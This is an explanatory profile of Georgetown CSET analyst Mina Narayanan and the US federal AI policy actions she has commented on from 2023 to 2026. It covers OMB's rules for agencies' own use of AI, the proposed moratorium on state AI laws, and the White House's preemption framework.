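# Mina Narayanan on US federal AI policy

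## Who Mina Narayanan is and which federal actions she comments on

Mina Narayanan is a senior research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. She studies how the United States governs artificial intelligence. CSET lists her specific fields as AI standards, AI risk management practices, and evaluations, which test how a system performs and where it fails. Since 2023 she has written about or commented on most of the main steps in federal AI policy under Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump, usually with colleagues.

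Narayanan has a bachelor's degree in software engineering from Auburn University, with a minor in political science, and a master's in public policy and management from Carnegie Mellon. She analysed research portfolios at the National Institute of Nursing Research using topic modelling, a statistical method for sorting large collections of text by subject. She then worked in the State Department's Bureau of Consular Affairs, where she monitored international child abduction cases and prepared correspondence about them. She now works at CSET in the group that studies AI assessment.

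### What counts as her view

Few items in her public record carry her name alone, so it matters what kind of document a given claim comes from.

Narayanan's research reports are the most careful part of her record, and she wrote them with others. *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (February 2025), by Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner, examines how researchers check their own claims that a recommendation system is "explainable" or "interpretable", meaning roughly that people can find out why it produced a given result. It ends with considerations for policymakers who want to support AI evaluations. Narayanan put her name to the findings, so it is fair to say she stands behind them, but we can't tell from a joint report which passages she wrote or whether she would have reached each finding alone.

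Narayanan's op-eds are also joint, but in them she and her co-authors argue for a position, so they are better evidence of what she wants the government to do. The clearest example is a 2025 piece in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, that she wrote with her CSET colleagues Jessica Ji and Vikram Venkatram. According to CSET's *AI governance* page, the three cautioned against a Senate proposal to ban state-level AI regulation for ten years and warned that it would undermine efforts to strengthen American innovation and national security. The same three later wrote for The National Interest about Trump's order on state AI laws. Two op-eds on one subject suggest that she has a settled interest in it, though the argument may have started with any of the three. Signed posts on CSET's website fall somewhere between the reports and the op-eds, since they are shorter than reports and come out faster.

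Comments that CSET files with the government are much weaker evidence about her personally. Federal agencies preparing a standard or rule often publish a request for information that anyone can answer. On 2 February 2024, CSET's Assessment and CyberAI teams answered a request from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about its tasks under Biden's executive order on AI. NIST is the Commerce Department body that writes voluntary AI standards and guidance. CSET includes the submission among the work related to Narayanan but filed it under the organisation's name, so attributing its recommendations to her personally would be a guess.

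Narayanan's remarks to journalists are hers alone, but they are short, and the journalist picks which sentences to print. On 9 July 2026 the technology news site TechCrunch published an article to which she contributed. According to CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), the article was about the lack of transparency in how the US government evaluates advanced models and approves their release. The article criticised this secrecy, but only the words the reporter attributes to her can be treated as her own criticism. She had more room in a long podcast interview in March 2024. AI, Government, and the Future's *Assessing Risks and Setting Effective AI Standards with Mina Narayanan* (2024) covered the need for standards and testing, the role of industry, funding, and coordination between the branches of government.

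### What each policy instrument can do

Congress has passed no general AI law. Federal AI policy has come mostly through executive orders, guidance from the White House budget office and voluntary technical standards, alongside narrower statutes. These differ greatly in whom they bind and how easily a new administration can undo them.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. Each order has a number, appears in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and, as Ballotpedia notes in *Executive Order*, cites the authority the president is acting under. That authority must come from the Constitution or a statute, and the order cannot exceed it. A typical order consists largely of tasks and deadlines for named officials. In the June 2026 order on frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, Trump gave the Secretary of Homeland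 Security 30 days to issue cybersecurity directives for civilian agencies and the director of the Office of Personnel Management 60 days to expand the hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists.

The text of that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also shows the limits. Under its general provisions, officials must carry out every task within existing law and the money Congress has appropriated. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order as grounds to sue the government. An official who misses a deadline therefore answers to the president, and an outside group cannot use the order to enforce the deadline in court. Trump also included a clause under which nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new AI models, which a president probably could not impose on companies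 without a statute anyway.

Executive orders mostly don't bind private companies directly. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory maintains AGORA, a database of AI laws and policy documents. Its entry for Biden's 2023 order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classifies the order as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector. The main exception is where Congress has already passed a law giving the president some power over companies. Biden used one such law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to require reports from developers of the largest models. A later president can easily undo an order by signing another one. Courts can also block an order that exceeds the president's authority, and Congress can override one by statute or refuse to fund the work.

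The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that prepares the president's budget and oversees how agencies run, issues memos on AI that bind federal agencies in their own use and purchase of AI systems. The memos affect a company only when it supplies an agency that writes their requirements into the contract. OMB can rescind or replace a memo without a vote in Congress, so a memo is nearly as easy to undo as an executive order. However, the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, so a new administration can rewrite the guidance but cannot lawfully eliminate it.

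A voluntary NIST standard is not legally binding on its own. NIST's best-known document in this field, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. CSET has published a template to help organisations adapt the framework. Voluntary guidance has legal consequences when an agency makes it a contract term or a legislature gives legal protection to companies that follow it. NIST can revise or withdraw its guidance at will, but organisations that have built their procedures around an old version may well keep using it, so the guidance can outlast the administration that issued it.

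An act of Congress is the strongest of the four. It can bind agencies, companies and individuals, create and fund new regulators, and displace state law (preemption). Both chambers must pass the same text, and then either the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Only a later act or a court ruling can undo the law.

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 illustrates the difference in durability. Congress enacted it on 1 January 2021 as part of a large defence bill, overriding Trump's veto. It survived Biden's term and Trump's return, and it still provides a legal definition of artificial intelligence. Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* includes Biden's 2023 order in the notes to the same chapter of federal law and describes it in the past tense.

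In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term covers whatever the statute already defines as AI. Trump could change the wording of press releases and reports by himself, but he needs Congress to change the statutory definition, so he gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for lawmakers to consider.

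Congress has passed no general AI law, but it does legislate on AI. A blog series listed on Narayanan's CSET profile used AGORA to analyse 147 AI-related laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Broader bills have had less success. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Three months later some House Democrats were asking the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

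### Timeline of federal actions, 2023 to 2026

Two documents in this list, the AI Action Plan and the legislative framework, belong to none of the four categories. The plan is a programme of work for agencies, and the framework is a set of proposals to Congress. Neither has legal force of its own.

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order (EO) 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI.
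- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes EO 14110 on the day he returns to office.
- 23 July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan, which, in the summary of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the later frontier-model order, called for removing "onerous regulations" that hold back American AI.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs EO 14365, which seeks to limit state AI laws.
- March 2026: The White House publishes a legislative framework for a national AI policy.
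- 2 June 2026: Trump signs EO 14409, which includes a plan for developers to give the government early access to frontier models voluntarily.
- 3 August 2026: The White House announces that it has finalised the voluntary testing framework but does not disclose the document or the testing metrics, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.
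- 29 September 2026: Trump signs the "super intelligence" order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new term confirms, while technology executives sign a separate accord, described by Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.
- Early October 2026: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force", as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and names four officials to lead it.
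- 8 November 2026: The Associated Press reports that the White House recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre to report informally to one of its offices, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

EO 14409 allowed 60 days for the testing framework. That period ended on Saturday 1 August, so the White House announced the framework on the next working day. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the White House had still not released the text. The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It cannot issue rules that bind companies, though its leaders can use whatever powers they hold in their existing posts.

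The Commerce Department centre in the November report is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This is apparently the new name of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models. The request to report to the White House raised concerns because the centre is, according to PBS News, an independent division of the department. The arrangement is informal, so it does not appear in the published orders.

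Narayanan's public record closely follows this sequence up to July 2026. The table pairs each federal action or proposal with an item from CSET's listings.

| Federal action or proposal | Item in her record | Whose words they are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EO 14110 | Response to NIST's request for information, February 2024 | CSET's |
| Senate proposal for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation | Op-ed in The Hill, 2025 | Ji, Venkatram and Narayanan's |
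| AI Action Plan | Remarks in the defence news site Defense One, 2025 | Hers, as selected by the journalist |
| EO 14365 | Op-ed in The National Interest | Venkatram, Narayanan and Ji's |
| March 2026 legislative framework | Post on CSET's *Assessment* page, 26 March 2026 | Narayanan, Ji and Venkatram's |
| Federal review of frontier models | Remarks in TechCrunch, July 2026 | Hers, as selected by the journalist |

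## The 2023 executive order and the rules for agencies' own use of AI

In Executive Order 14110, Biden gave AI tasks to much of the federal government and to some private companies. NIST had to write guidance, including a generative AI companion to its risk management framework (generative AI systems produce text, images or other content) and guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. Companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and its red-team test results. OMB had to write rules for agencies' own use of AI. It published a draft on 1 November 2023, two days after the order, and invited comments. Narayanan contributed to CSET's comments on the draft.

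### How the draft rules worked

In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Shalanda Young (2023), then OMB's director, proposed that each agency appoint a Chief AI Officer within 60 days of the final memo. The officer would promote AI within the agency and manage its risks. At the 24 large agencies that the Chief Financial Officers Act covers, the officer would be vice-chair of a board of senior officials that met at least quarterly.

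Most of the duties applied only to AI that could do serious harm, and OMB wrote two lists to help agencies identify it. The safety-impacting list included AI that controls dams, power grids, vehicles or voting infrastructure. The rights-impacting list included facial matching by police, asylum decisions, hiring, credit scoring and decisions about government benefits. OMB presumed that AI with a meaningful influence on any of these outcomes belonged in the corresponding category. A Chief AI Officer could decide otherwise only after a documented assessment of the particular system, and had to tell OMB within 30 days. The lists weren't exhaustive, so agencies also had to check their other uses against general definitions.

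For AI in either category, an agency had to follow a set of minimum practices by 1 August 2024 or stop using the system. Before deployment, it had to test the system in realistic conditions, get a review from someone outside the development team, and write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, risks and data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency could not use the system. Once the system was running, staff had to monitor it and repeat a human review at least once a year.

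Agencies using rights-impacting AI also had to test for disparities between demographic groups, consult the people affected, notify individuals when AI contributed to a decision against them, and offer appeals and, where practicable, a human alternative. A Chief AI Officer could waive a required practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or hinder critical operations.

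Each agency would also publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses, with exemptions for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. From 2024, the inventory would identify the safety-impacting and rights-impacting uses and explain how the agency was managing their risks.

### What CSET asked for and what OMB adopted

CSET replied on 5 December 2023, the last day for comments. Its web page for the response, Baker (2023), in *Comment on OMB RFC on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, lists only Tessa Baker, the director of communications, who compiled it. The response itself, by Baker, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), names nine contributors "and others". Narayanan is one of the nine, but CSET credits no passage to any individual, so the requests below are CSET's and not specifically hers. (Anyone looking up the order from CSET's text should know that it misnumbers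 EO 14110 as 14410.)

OMB published the final memo, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, together with a reply to commenters. The reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), answers 208 submissions by theme and names no commenter. Where the final memo matches a CSET request, others may well have asked for the same thing.

CSET's main worry about the new officers was that they would be responsible for risks without clear budget or approval authority. Baker and colleagues argued that such an officer might be unable to enforce the order, prevent a risky use or keep track of what the agency was adopting. They wanted officers to take part in capital planning, the process by which an agency decides which technology projects to fund. They also urged OMB to "strongly consider" giving officers approval authority over new AI investments, in effect a veto.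 The draft already told officers to keep non-compliant AI out of use, but a veto over investments would let them act earlier, when the agency might not yet have paid for the system.

CSET also thought the job was too broad for one person or a small team to do well. It therefore recommended that large agencies not give the role to someone who was already chief information officer or chief technology officer. This concern about workload is in slight tension with the veto, which would add a review of every new AI project to a job that was already too big. A full-time officer with enough staff could probably handle the reviews as well.

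OMB adopted neither idea. Under the final memo (Young, 2024), officers advise the chief financial officer and recommend priorities for investment. OMB's reply to comments does not discuss approval authority. Some commenters had suggested that officers hold a second job only temporarily, and OMB answered that agencies differ too much in size, mission and budget for stricter rules. The final wording moved away from CSET's position. The draft required AI to be the officer's "primary role" at a large agency, while the final memo required only that it be "a primary role" and newly named chief information officers among the officials an agency could appoint.

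CSET wanted fewer new governance bodies because it expected them to add paperwork and delay results. It pointed out that existing bodies already oversee the data, computing power and people that AI depends on. OMB's draft already let agencies use an existing body if the deputy secretary chaired it, the Chief AI Officer was vice-chair and the required offices had seats, so CSET was mostly endorsing an option in the draft. CSET also suggested that coordination between agencies start from the existing council of chief information officers, but OMB planned to work through a council of Chief AI Officers, in line with Biden's order.

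### Data, incidents and stopping a system

The draft required agencies to document where a system's data came from and whether it suited the task. CSET also wanted them to describe how the data was collected and prepared, what was missing from it, and what they assumed it represented. Baker and colleagues illustrated the last point with health spending. An agency that wants to direct extra care to the sickest patients might use past spending as a proxy for need. This works only if equally sick people seek care at the same rate. People who avoid doctors because of the cost or the distance will have low spending however ill they are, and the system will rank them as healthy. Testing the system against more spending data wouldn't reveal the error, because it may predict spending very well.

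Other commenters wanted lighter data requirements. They argued that nobody could fully document training sets of hundreds of gigabytes and that vendors might have to reveal trade secrets. OMB kept some requirements for vendors' data because flawed training data affects how a system performs later, but it accepted "sufficient descriptive information" in place of exhaustive records. The final memo covers the origin and preparation of data. OMB did not mention assumptions or gaps in its reply. The health-spending error came from a mistaken assumption, so an agency could fully describe how it prepared its data and still miss the error.

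CSET also asked for a system, ideally run by OMB, to identify, record and report AI incidents, meaning harms and near-harms involving an AI system. Agencies would investigate the causes and use the findings to prevent repeats. CSET wanted reporting to be mandatory so that the staff who work directly with a system would pass on what they saw. It wanted the public inventories to include incidents too, so that the government and the public could see what kinds of problems were emerging. OMB's reply addresses none of this. This is probably the most important of CSET's unanswered requests, since an agency without incident reports from others has to discover each kind of failure for itself.

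OMB's draft told agencies to stop using AI once its risks exceeded an acceptable level and they could not practicably reduce them. CSET also asked that agencies decide before deployment what would trigger an immediate review or a suspension, and prepare a response plan. It thought this especially important where other organisations' systems depend on the AI. Shutting down such a system can itself be disruptive, and officials deciding during a failure may be tempted to wait. CSET suggested the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons as a model for rules on human intervention and override. OMB kept the duty to stop using non-compliant AI but did not discuss triggers set in advance.

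### The lists and the inventories

CSET found OMB's lists fairly comprehensive but wanted to move voting infrastructure from the safety list to the rights list, because rights-impacting systems faced extra checks such as user testing and public comment. It also proposed adding several uses to the rights list, including detecting gunshots, forecasting migration, assessing student performance and allocating work to employees in real time.

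OMB added some of the uses that commenters proposed and rejected others. It considered whether a federal agency was likely to use AI in that way, whether the use was specific enough to manage, and whether the draft already covered it. OMB cites predicting the location of a crime, which CSET had also raised, as an example of a suggestion it received, but does not say in its reply whether it added that use.

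CSET wanted each inventory entry to include a risk rating, so that readers could easily see which of an agency's uses were riskier. It also asked for costs and the skills of the staff involved, which would let the public and researchers judge whether a system was worth the money. OMB rejected a separate proposal to sort AI into high, limited and low risk, as the European Union does in its AI Act, because it considered its own approach more streamlined. That proposal went further than CSET's, since the tiers would have determined an agency's legal duties as well as informing readers. Under the final memo, agencies had to label safety-impacting and rights-impacting uses and describe their risks, but someone comparing two rights-impacting systems would still have to work out which was more dangerous.

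Baker and colleagues also called the timetable aggressive and expected agencies to take money from other work to meet it. Many commenters objected to the August deadline, and OMB moved it to 1 December 2024. CSET asked for model contract language, but OMB left procurement to separate guidance. CSET and other commenters also said agencies should start from what they need and ignore the hype. OMB answered that the draft already told agencies to use evidence to decide whether AI suited a task.

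CSET's comment to NIST in February 2024 returned to some of these subjects. It covered six topics: red-teaming; how to define an error, incident or negative impact; the technical requirements for managing them; risk management and governance; how to get organisations to adopt AI standards; and where and with whom to develop those standards. Two of the six topics concerned incidents. The comment came eight weeks before OMB published a reply that left out incident reporting. CSET based the comment on six of its own publications, including a framework for classifying AI harms and a study of how to collect incident reports.

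### What changed after the revocation

Shortly before Trump returned to office, Narayanan told the news outlet GZERO Media that she expected lighter regulation than under Biden but no major shift (Scott Nover, *5 AI trends to watch in 2025*, 7 January 2025). She believed the new administration would continue to prioritise AI safety, the domestic AI industry and American leadership.

Trump revoked EO 14110 thirteen days later. This was a major shift for developers of the largest models, because their duty to report to the government depended on the order. The rules for agencies lasted longer, since M-24-10 was also based on two statutes. On 23 January Trump signed EO 14179, which directed OMB to revise the memo, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance* (2025). OMB replaced it on 3 April with M-25-21. By then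 the December 2024 deadline for the old minimum practices had passed.

Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, said in the White House (2025) announcement that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, largely because of unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the new OMB director, Russell Vought (2025), accordingly told agencies to remove barriers to AI, but he kept much of the structure of the Biden rules, including the officers, the inventories and a set of minimum practices. The table compares the two memos on the points CSET had raised.

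| CSET's request, December 2023 | M-24-10 and OMB's reply, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No second major job for officers at large agencies | Existing officials eligible, including chief information officers | The same |
| Approval authority over new AI investments | Advice to the chief financial officer | Advice to the agency head and chief financial officer |
| Existing bodies instead of new ones | Already an option in the 2023 draft | Allowed |
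| Documentation of data collection, preparation, assumptions and gaps | Origin and preparation of data | Summary of data, including collection and preparation |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Not discussed in the reply | No such duty |
| Conditions for suspension set before deployment | Duty to stop using non-compliant AI | Plan to discontinue high-impact AI that performs badly |
| Risk ratings in inventories | Safety and rights labels, with details of risks | No rating; OMB to decide what inventories contain |

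The 2025 memo came closer to CSET's position on suspending AI systems. An agency now needs a plan for taking a high-impact system out of use, although it doesn't have to specify in advance what would trigger the plan. Vought also told officers to support efforts to track AI spending and required impact assessments to include costs and expected savings. CSET had wanted such figures in the public inventories, but M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish them there.

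Officers lost some control, however. Under the 2023 draft, only the Chief AI Officer could decide that a listed use did not belong in the risky category. Under M-25-21, another official can decide this by notifying the officer in writing, though the officer can reverse the decision. Vought also told agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of AI, so that they could act quickly. Officers still grant waivers and decide whether small pilot projects can go ahead without the full minimum practices. But CSET had worried in 2023 that officers would lack the authority to prevent risky uses, and these changes strengthen that concern.

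Vought also merged the safety and rights categories into one, "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. This made CSET's proposal to move voting systems from one list to the other moot, because all high-impact uses now require the same practices. The new list of presumed high-impact uses does not name elections or education, though the general definition could still cover both. Agencies must still test high-impact systems, monitor them and offer appeals. They no longer have a general duty under the memo to notify people when AI contributes to a decision against them, or to let them choose a human alternative.

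Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to put the new practices in place. They must now document compliance for every high-impact use or safely stop using the AI. Outsiders can't easily tell how well agencies are complying. Agencies publish compliance plans, inventories and summaries of their waivers, but each decides which of its uses count as high-impact, so a short list could mean that an agency is cautious in using AI or that it reads the definition narrowly.

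In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists described M-25-21 as partly similar to the Biden guidance but more flexible and agency-driven. The federation had previously found that agencies and vendors struggle to work out when in a purchase to assess risk. Including the Chief AI Officer in capital planning, as CSET proposed in 2023, might have helped with this.

### The AI Action Plan

According to an unsigned CSET summary, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST and industry to develop incident-response standards that include AI, and for agencies' chief information security officers to consult the Chief AI Officer during an incident. This is narrower than CSET's 2023 request. The plan adds AI to existing cybersecurity procedures, but CSET had also wanted reports of near misses and of harm from malfunctions not caused by an attack, such as a benefits system wrongly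 rejecting claims.

Narayanan commented by email on other parts of the plan for Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race* (2025). She welcomed recommendations for the Departments of Labor and Commerce to help states identify workers who lose their jobs to AI, fund training before workers need it, and try out rapid retraining. She said these measures could support a workforce able to deal with present and future AI challenges. In her GZERO interview, she had asked whether Trump would continue to support H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers, or find other ways to strengthen the AI workforce. According to the CSET summary, the plan does not mention immigration.

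She was more critical of the plan's approach to the states. The administration wanted agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, and Narayanan warned that the plan "risks chilling the very type of activity that is needed" for national security and the domestic AI industry. CSET's notice of the article quotes only her praise for the retraining measures. Defense One also reported that the state activities she had in mind were developing the workforce, giving small businesses fair access to computing power, and creating institutions to share information about emerging AI risks. None of these restricts AI companies, so her objection is narrower than a defence of every state AI law.

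## Whether Washington should stop states from regulating AI

Three weeks before the administration published its Action Plan, the Senate rejected a much stronger measure against state AI laws, a federal ban on enforcing them. Congress can displace state law because the Constitution makes federal statutes supreme. When it does, it usually writes rules of its own. In nuclear power, for example, a federal regulator controls radiation safety, and states cannot set their own safety rules for reactors. The proposed ban would have blocked state AI rules without putting federal ones in their place.

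### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing the ban. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems, according to CSET's June newsletter. Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes a narrow exemption for criminal laws, and Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* describes another for "generally applicable" laws, which cover everyone whether or not they use AI. A state could still have prosecuted fraud committed with a chatbot, but it could not have enforced special testing rules for chatbots.

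Supporters wanted consistent rules and time for Congress to write a national framework, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. They included Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and reportedly Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

Republicans were trying to pass the ban through budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate by a simple majority but excludes provisions that aren't about the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore linked the ban to $500 million in federal grants for AI infrastructure. CSET's newsletter described this as a voluntary arrangement in which states would pause regulation in return for money. But the Center for American Progress said Cruz's first text would have bound every state, including those that refused the money, and that his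 revision still amounted to a blanket ban.

Opponents included 40 state attorneys general, more than 260 state legislators from both parties, over 140 civil society groups, and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn. A five-year compromise failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

Narayanan, Jessica Ji and Vikram Venkatram published their op-ed in The Hill on 19 June, when the ban was already in difficulty. CSET's notice of the same title, *States are regulating AI when Congress won’t. Don’t take away their power* (2025), gives only their conclusion, that the ban would harm innovation and national security. The title adds that states are acting because Congress won't. If that is right, a ban on state laws would leave AI with fewer rules for up to a decade.

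### How much AI law Congress has already passed

Narayanan and Sonali Subbu Rathinam wrote the AGORA study of 147 federal AI laws, which came out in two parts in July 2025. They sorted the laws by origin, area of application, governance strategy, and the risks and harms they addressed. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* reports that, "contrary to conventional wisdom", Congress had enacted many AI-related laws and provisions.

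Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam (2025) reported in *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* that most of the 147 items came from National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual bills that set defence policy, and applied to national security. Congress enacted five such acts in the study's period, January 2020 to March 2025, so at least 74 of the items came from five bills. A one-off duty to write a report also counts as much toward the total as a binding prohibition. The second part of the study concludes that Congress is in the early days of governing AI.

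This qualifies the premise in the op-ed's title. Congress does legislate on AI, but mainly for the military and public safety. State lawmakers have focused more on employers, landlords, insurers and AI companies. Federal discrimination and consumer law still applies to those businesses. But a moratorium in 2025 would have removed many of the rules written specifically for their use of AI, and Congress had written few such rules itself.

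### Executive Order 14365

Supporters of the ban also failed to add it to the defence bill for 2026. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead issued an executive order, EO 14365, which told federal agencies to put pressure on states in several ways. The order does not itself preempt, repeal or invalidate any state AI law, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* notes.

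Attorney General Pam Bondi set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department on 9 January 2026. Its lawyers can sue a state and argue that the state's AI law is unconstitutional or that an existing federal law overrides it. The state law stays in force unless a judge blocks it. The second argument is hard to make while Congress has passed so few civilian AI laws that a state law could conflict with.

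Trump also gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to identify "onerous" state AI laws and recommend cases for the task force. As of 27 March, the department had still not released its evaluation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The list would not change any state's law, but the next step depends on it.

That step concerns the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, a fund of about $42 billion for extending internet access. Under the order, states with laws on the list lose, as far as federal law allows, their "non-deployment" funds, which are roughly what is left after they pay for building networks. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants. A state could lose money this way even if no court had ruled against its law. However, Congress set the broadband programme's terms in the 2021 statute that created it, so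 a state could argue that the Commerce Department had added a condition Congress never approved.

Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI that would override conflicting state rules. He asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. Neither of these independent agencies can override state law without authority from Congress.

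Finally, Trump told two White House officials to draft a federal law. According to a CQ Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax, the draft was to leave in place state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' purchase and use of AI.

Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) called it "far from certain" that the federal push would succeed and expected it to face significant obstacles in court. *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), criticised the administration for targeting state laws well before it had a durable federal framework for AI.

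Venkatram, Narayanan and Ji analysed the order in The National Interest on 29 January 2026. According to CSET's *The Complicated Politics of Trump’s New AI Executive Order* (2026), they examined the legal, political and governance challenges created by this way of limiting state regulation. The CSET notice is too short to show which legal theory they doubted, whether they would accept preemption in another form, or whether they share the objections of Ropes & Gray and CSIS.

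### The White House framework of March 2026

The two officials' work led to the National Policy Framework for AI, which the White House released on 20 March 2026. Narayanan, Ji and Venkatram analysed it six days later in a CSET post, which is the fullest account of their thinking on preemption.

The White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens. States would keep their laws of general applicability, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. They could not regulate three areas, which the post for CSET lists as follows:

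- how companies develop AI;
- uses of AI for things that people may lawfully do without it;
- developers' liability when third parties use their models unlawfully.

The authors call these categories broad, and most of their questions concern the one about lawful activity. They ask whether it covers AI decision-making in high-risk areas such as employment and healthcare. An employer may lawfully reject a job applicant, so a state might be unable to require checks on software that rejects applicants. They also suggest a narrower purpose, stopping states from imposing safety restrictions on AI that other technologies don't face, such as requiring models to refuse harmful requests.

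Lawfare, a site on law and national security, suggests that the White House may have had laws like Colorado's AI Act in mind. The act requires businesses that use AI for important decisions about hiring, lending, housing or health care to assess its impact every year and run a risk management programme. A manager who makes the same decisions without AI must obey discrimination law but has none of these extra duties. On the broad reading, Colorado could not enforce those duties. In March the act had not yet taken effect, and Lawfare thought Colorado might well amend it before it did. By October there was a court fight over Colorado, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

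The authors' sharpest criticism concerns the other two areas. If states can't regulate AI development or penalise developers for what users do, the federal government presumably has to, but the White House did not say when or how Congress should act. Given the administration's preference for light regulation, the authors infer that it would like Congress to ban state action in these areas and then not regulate them itself. The framework does ask Congress for some new protections, notably for children, but this inference about motive fits what the White House published on developers' duties.

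The White House framework's only recommendation on frontier AI was that the appropriate agencies understand and plan for possible national security concerns. The authors found this consistent with the White House's earlier positions and wondered how future bills would interact with state policies. That question has since become more pressing. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A federal ban on state regulation of AI development could displace much of these laws.

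Narayanan and her colleagues also noticed that the White House explicitly protected state child safety laws from preemption, but not state laws on deepfakes and identity theft, which many states have. Child safety had not been a core part of Trump's AI strategy, and they suggested that the administration may have made it prominent because it recognised a bipartisan concern, or because putting popular proposals first would make preemption easier to accept. They read the section on censorship, which asks Congress to limit the executive branch's power over AI content, as an attempt to stop a later president from reversing the administration's position with another order.

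### Blackburn's alternative

Two days before the White House released its framework, Senator Blackburn published a draft called the TRUMP AI AMERICA Act. She had helped defeat the moratorium in 2025, so her draft indicated what a Republican opponent of a blanket ban might accept. The bill would preempt state AI laws only where they conflict with its own protections. For instance, states could still protect minors more strongly than the federal standard requires, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*.

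Blackburn's approach would leave in place a state law on a subject Congress has not addressed, because the law would contradict no federal rule. The White House approach could override the same law simply because it concerned AI development.

Blackburn would also regulate companies more heavily. She proposed a duty of care for AI developers, which would legally require them to take reasonable precautions against harm. She also proposed ending Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The CSET authors expected industry to oppose both proposals intensely.

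### How the forecast for Congress has fared

In March 2026, the three authors thought Congress was unlikely to pass the framework as written and expected preemption to meet resistance in both parties. They called the framework an opening move in a negotiation and expected both sides to shift their positions. They also thought the framework might increase pressure on Congress to act before the November midterm elections. They named two proposals that could win bipartisan support, which were tracking how AI changes the tasks within jobs and giving agencies the technical capacity to deal with frontier AI's national security risks.

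The prediction about preemption has held up. By early December 2026, Congress had not adopted the framework or any other general preemption of state AI laws. The prediction was fairly safe, though, given the 99–1 vote the year before.

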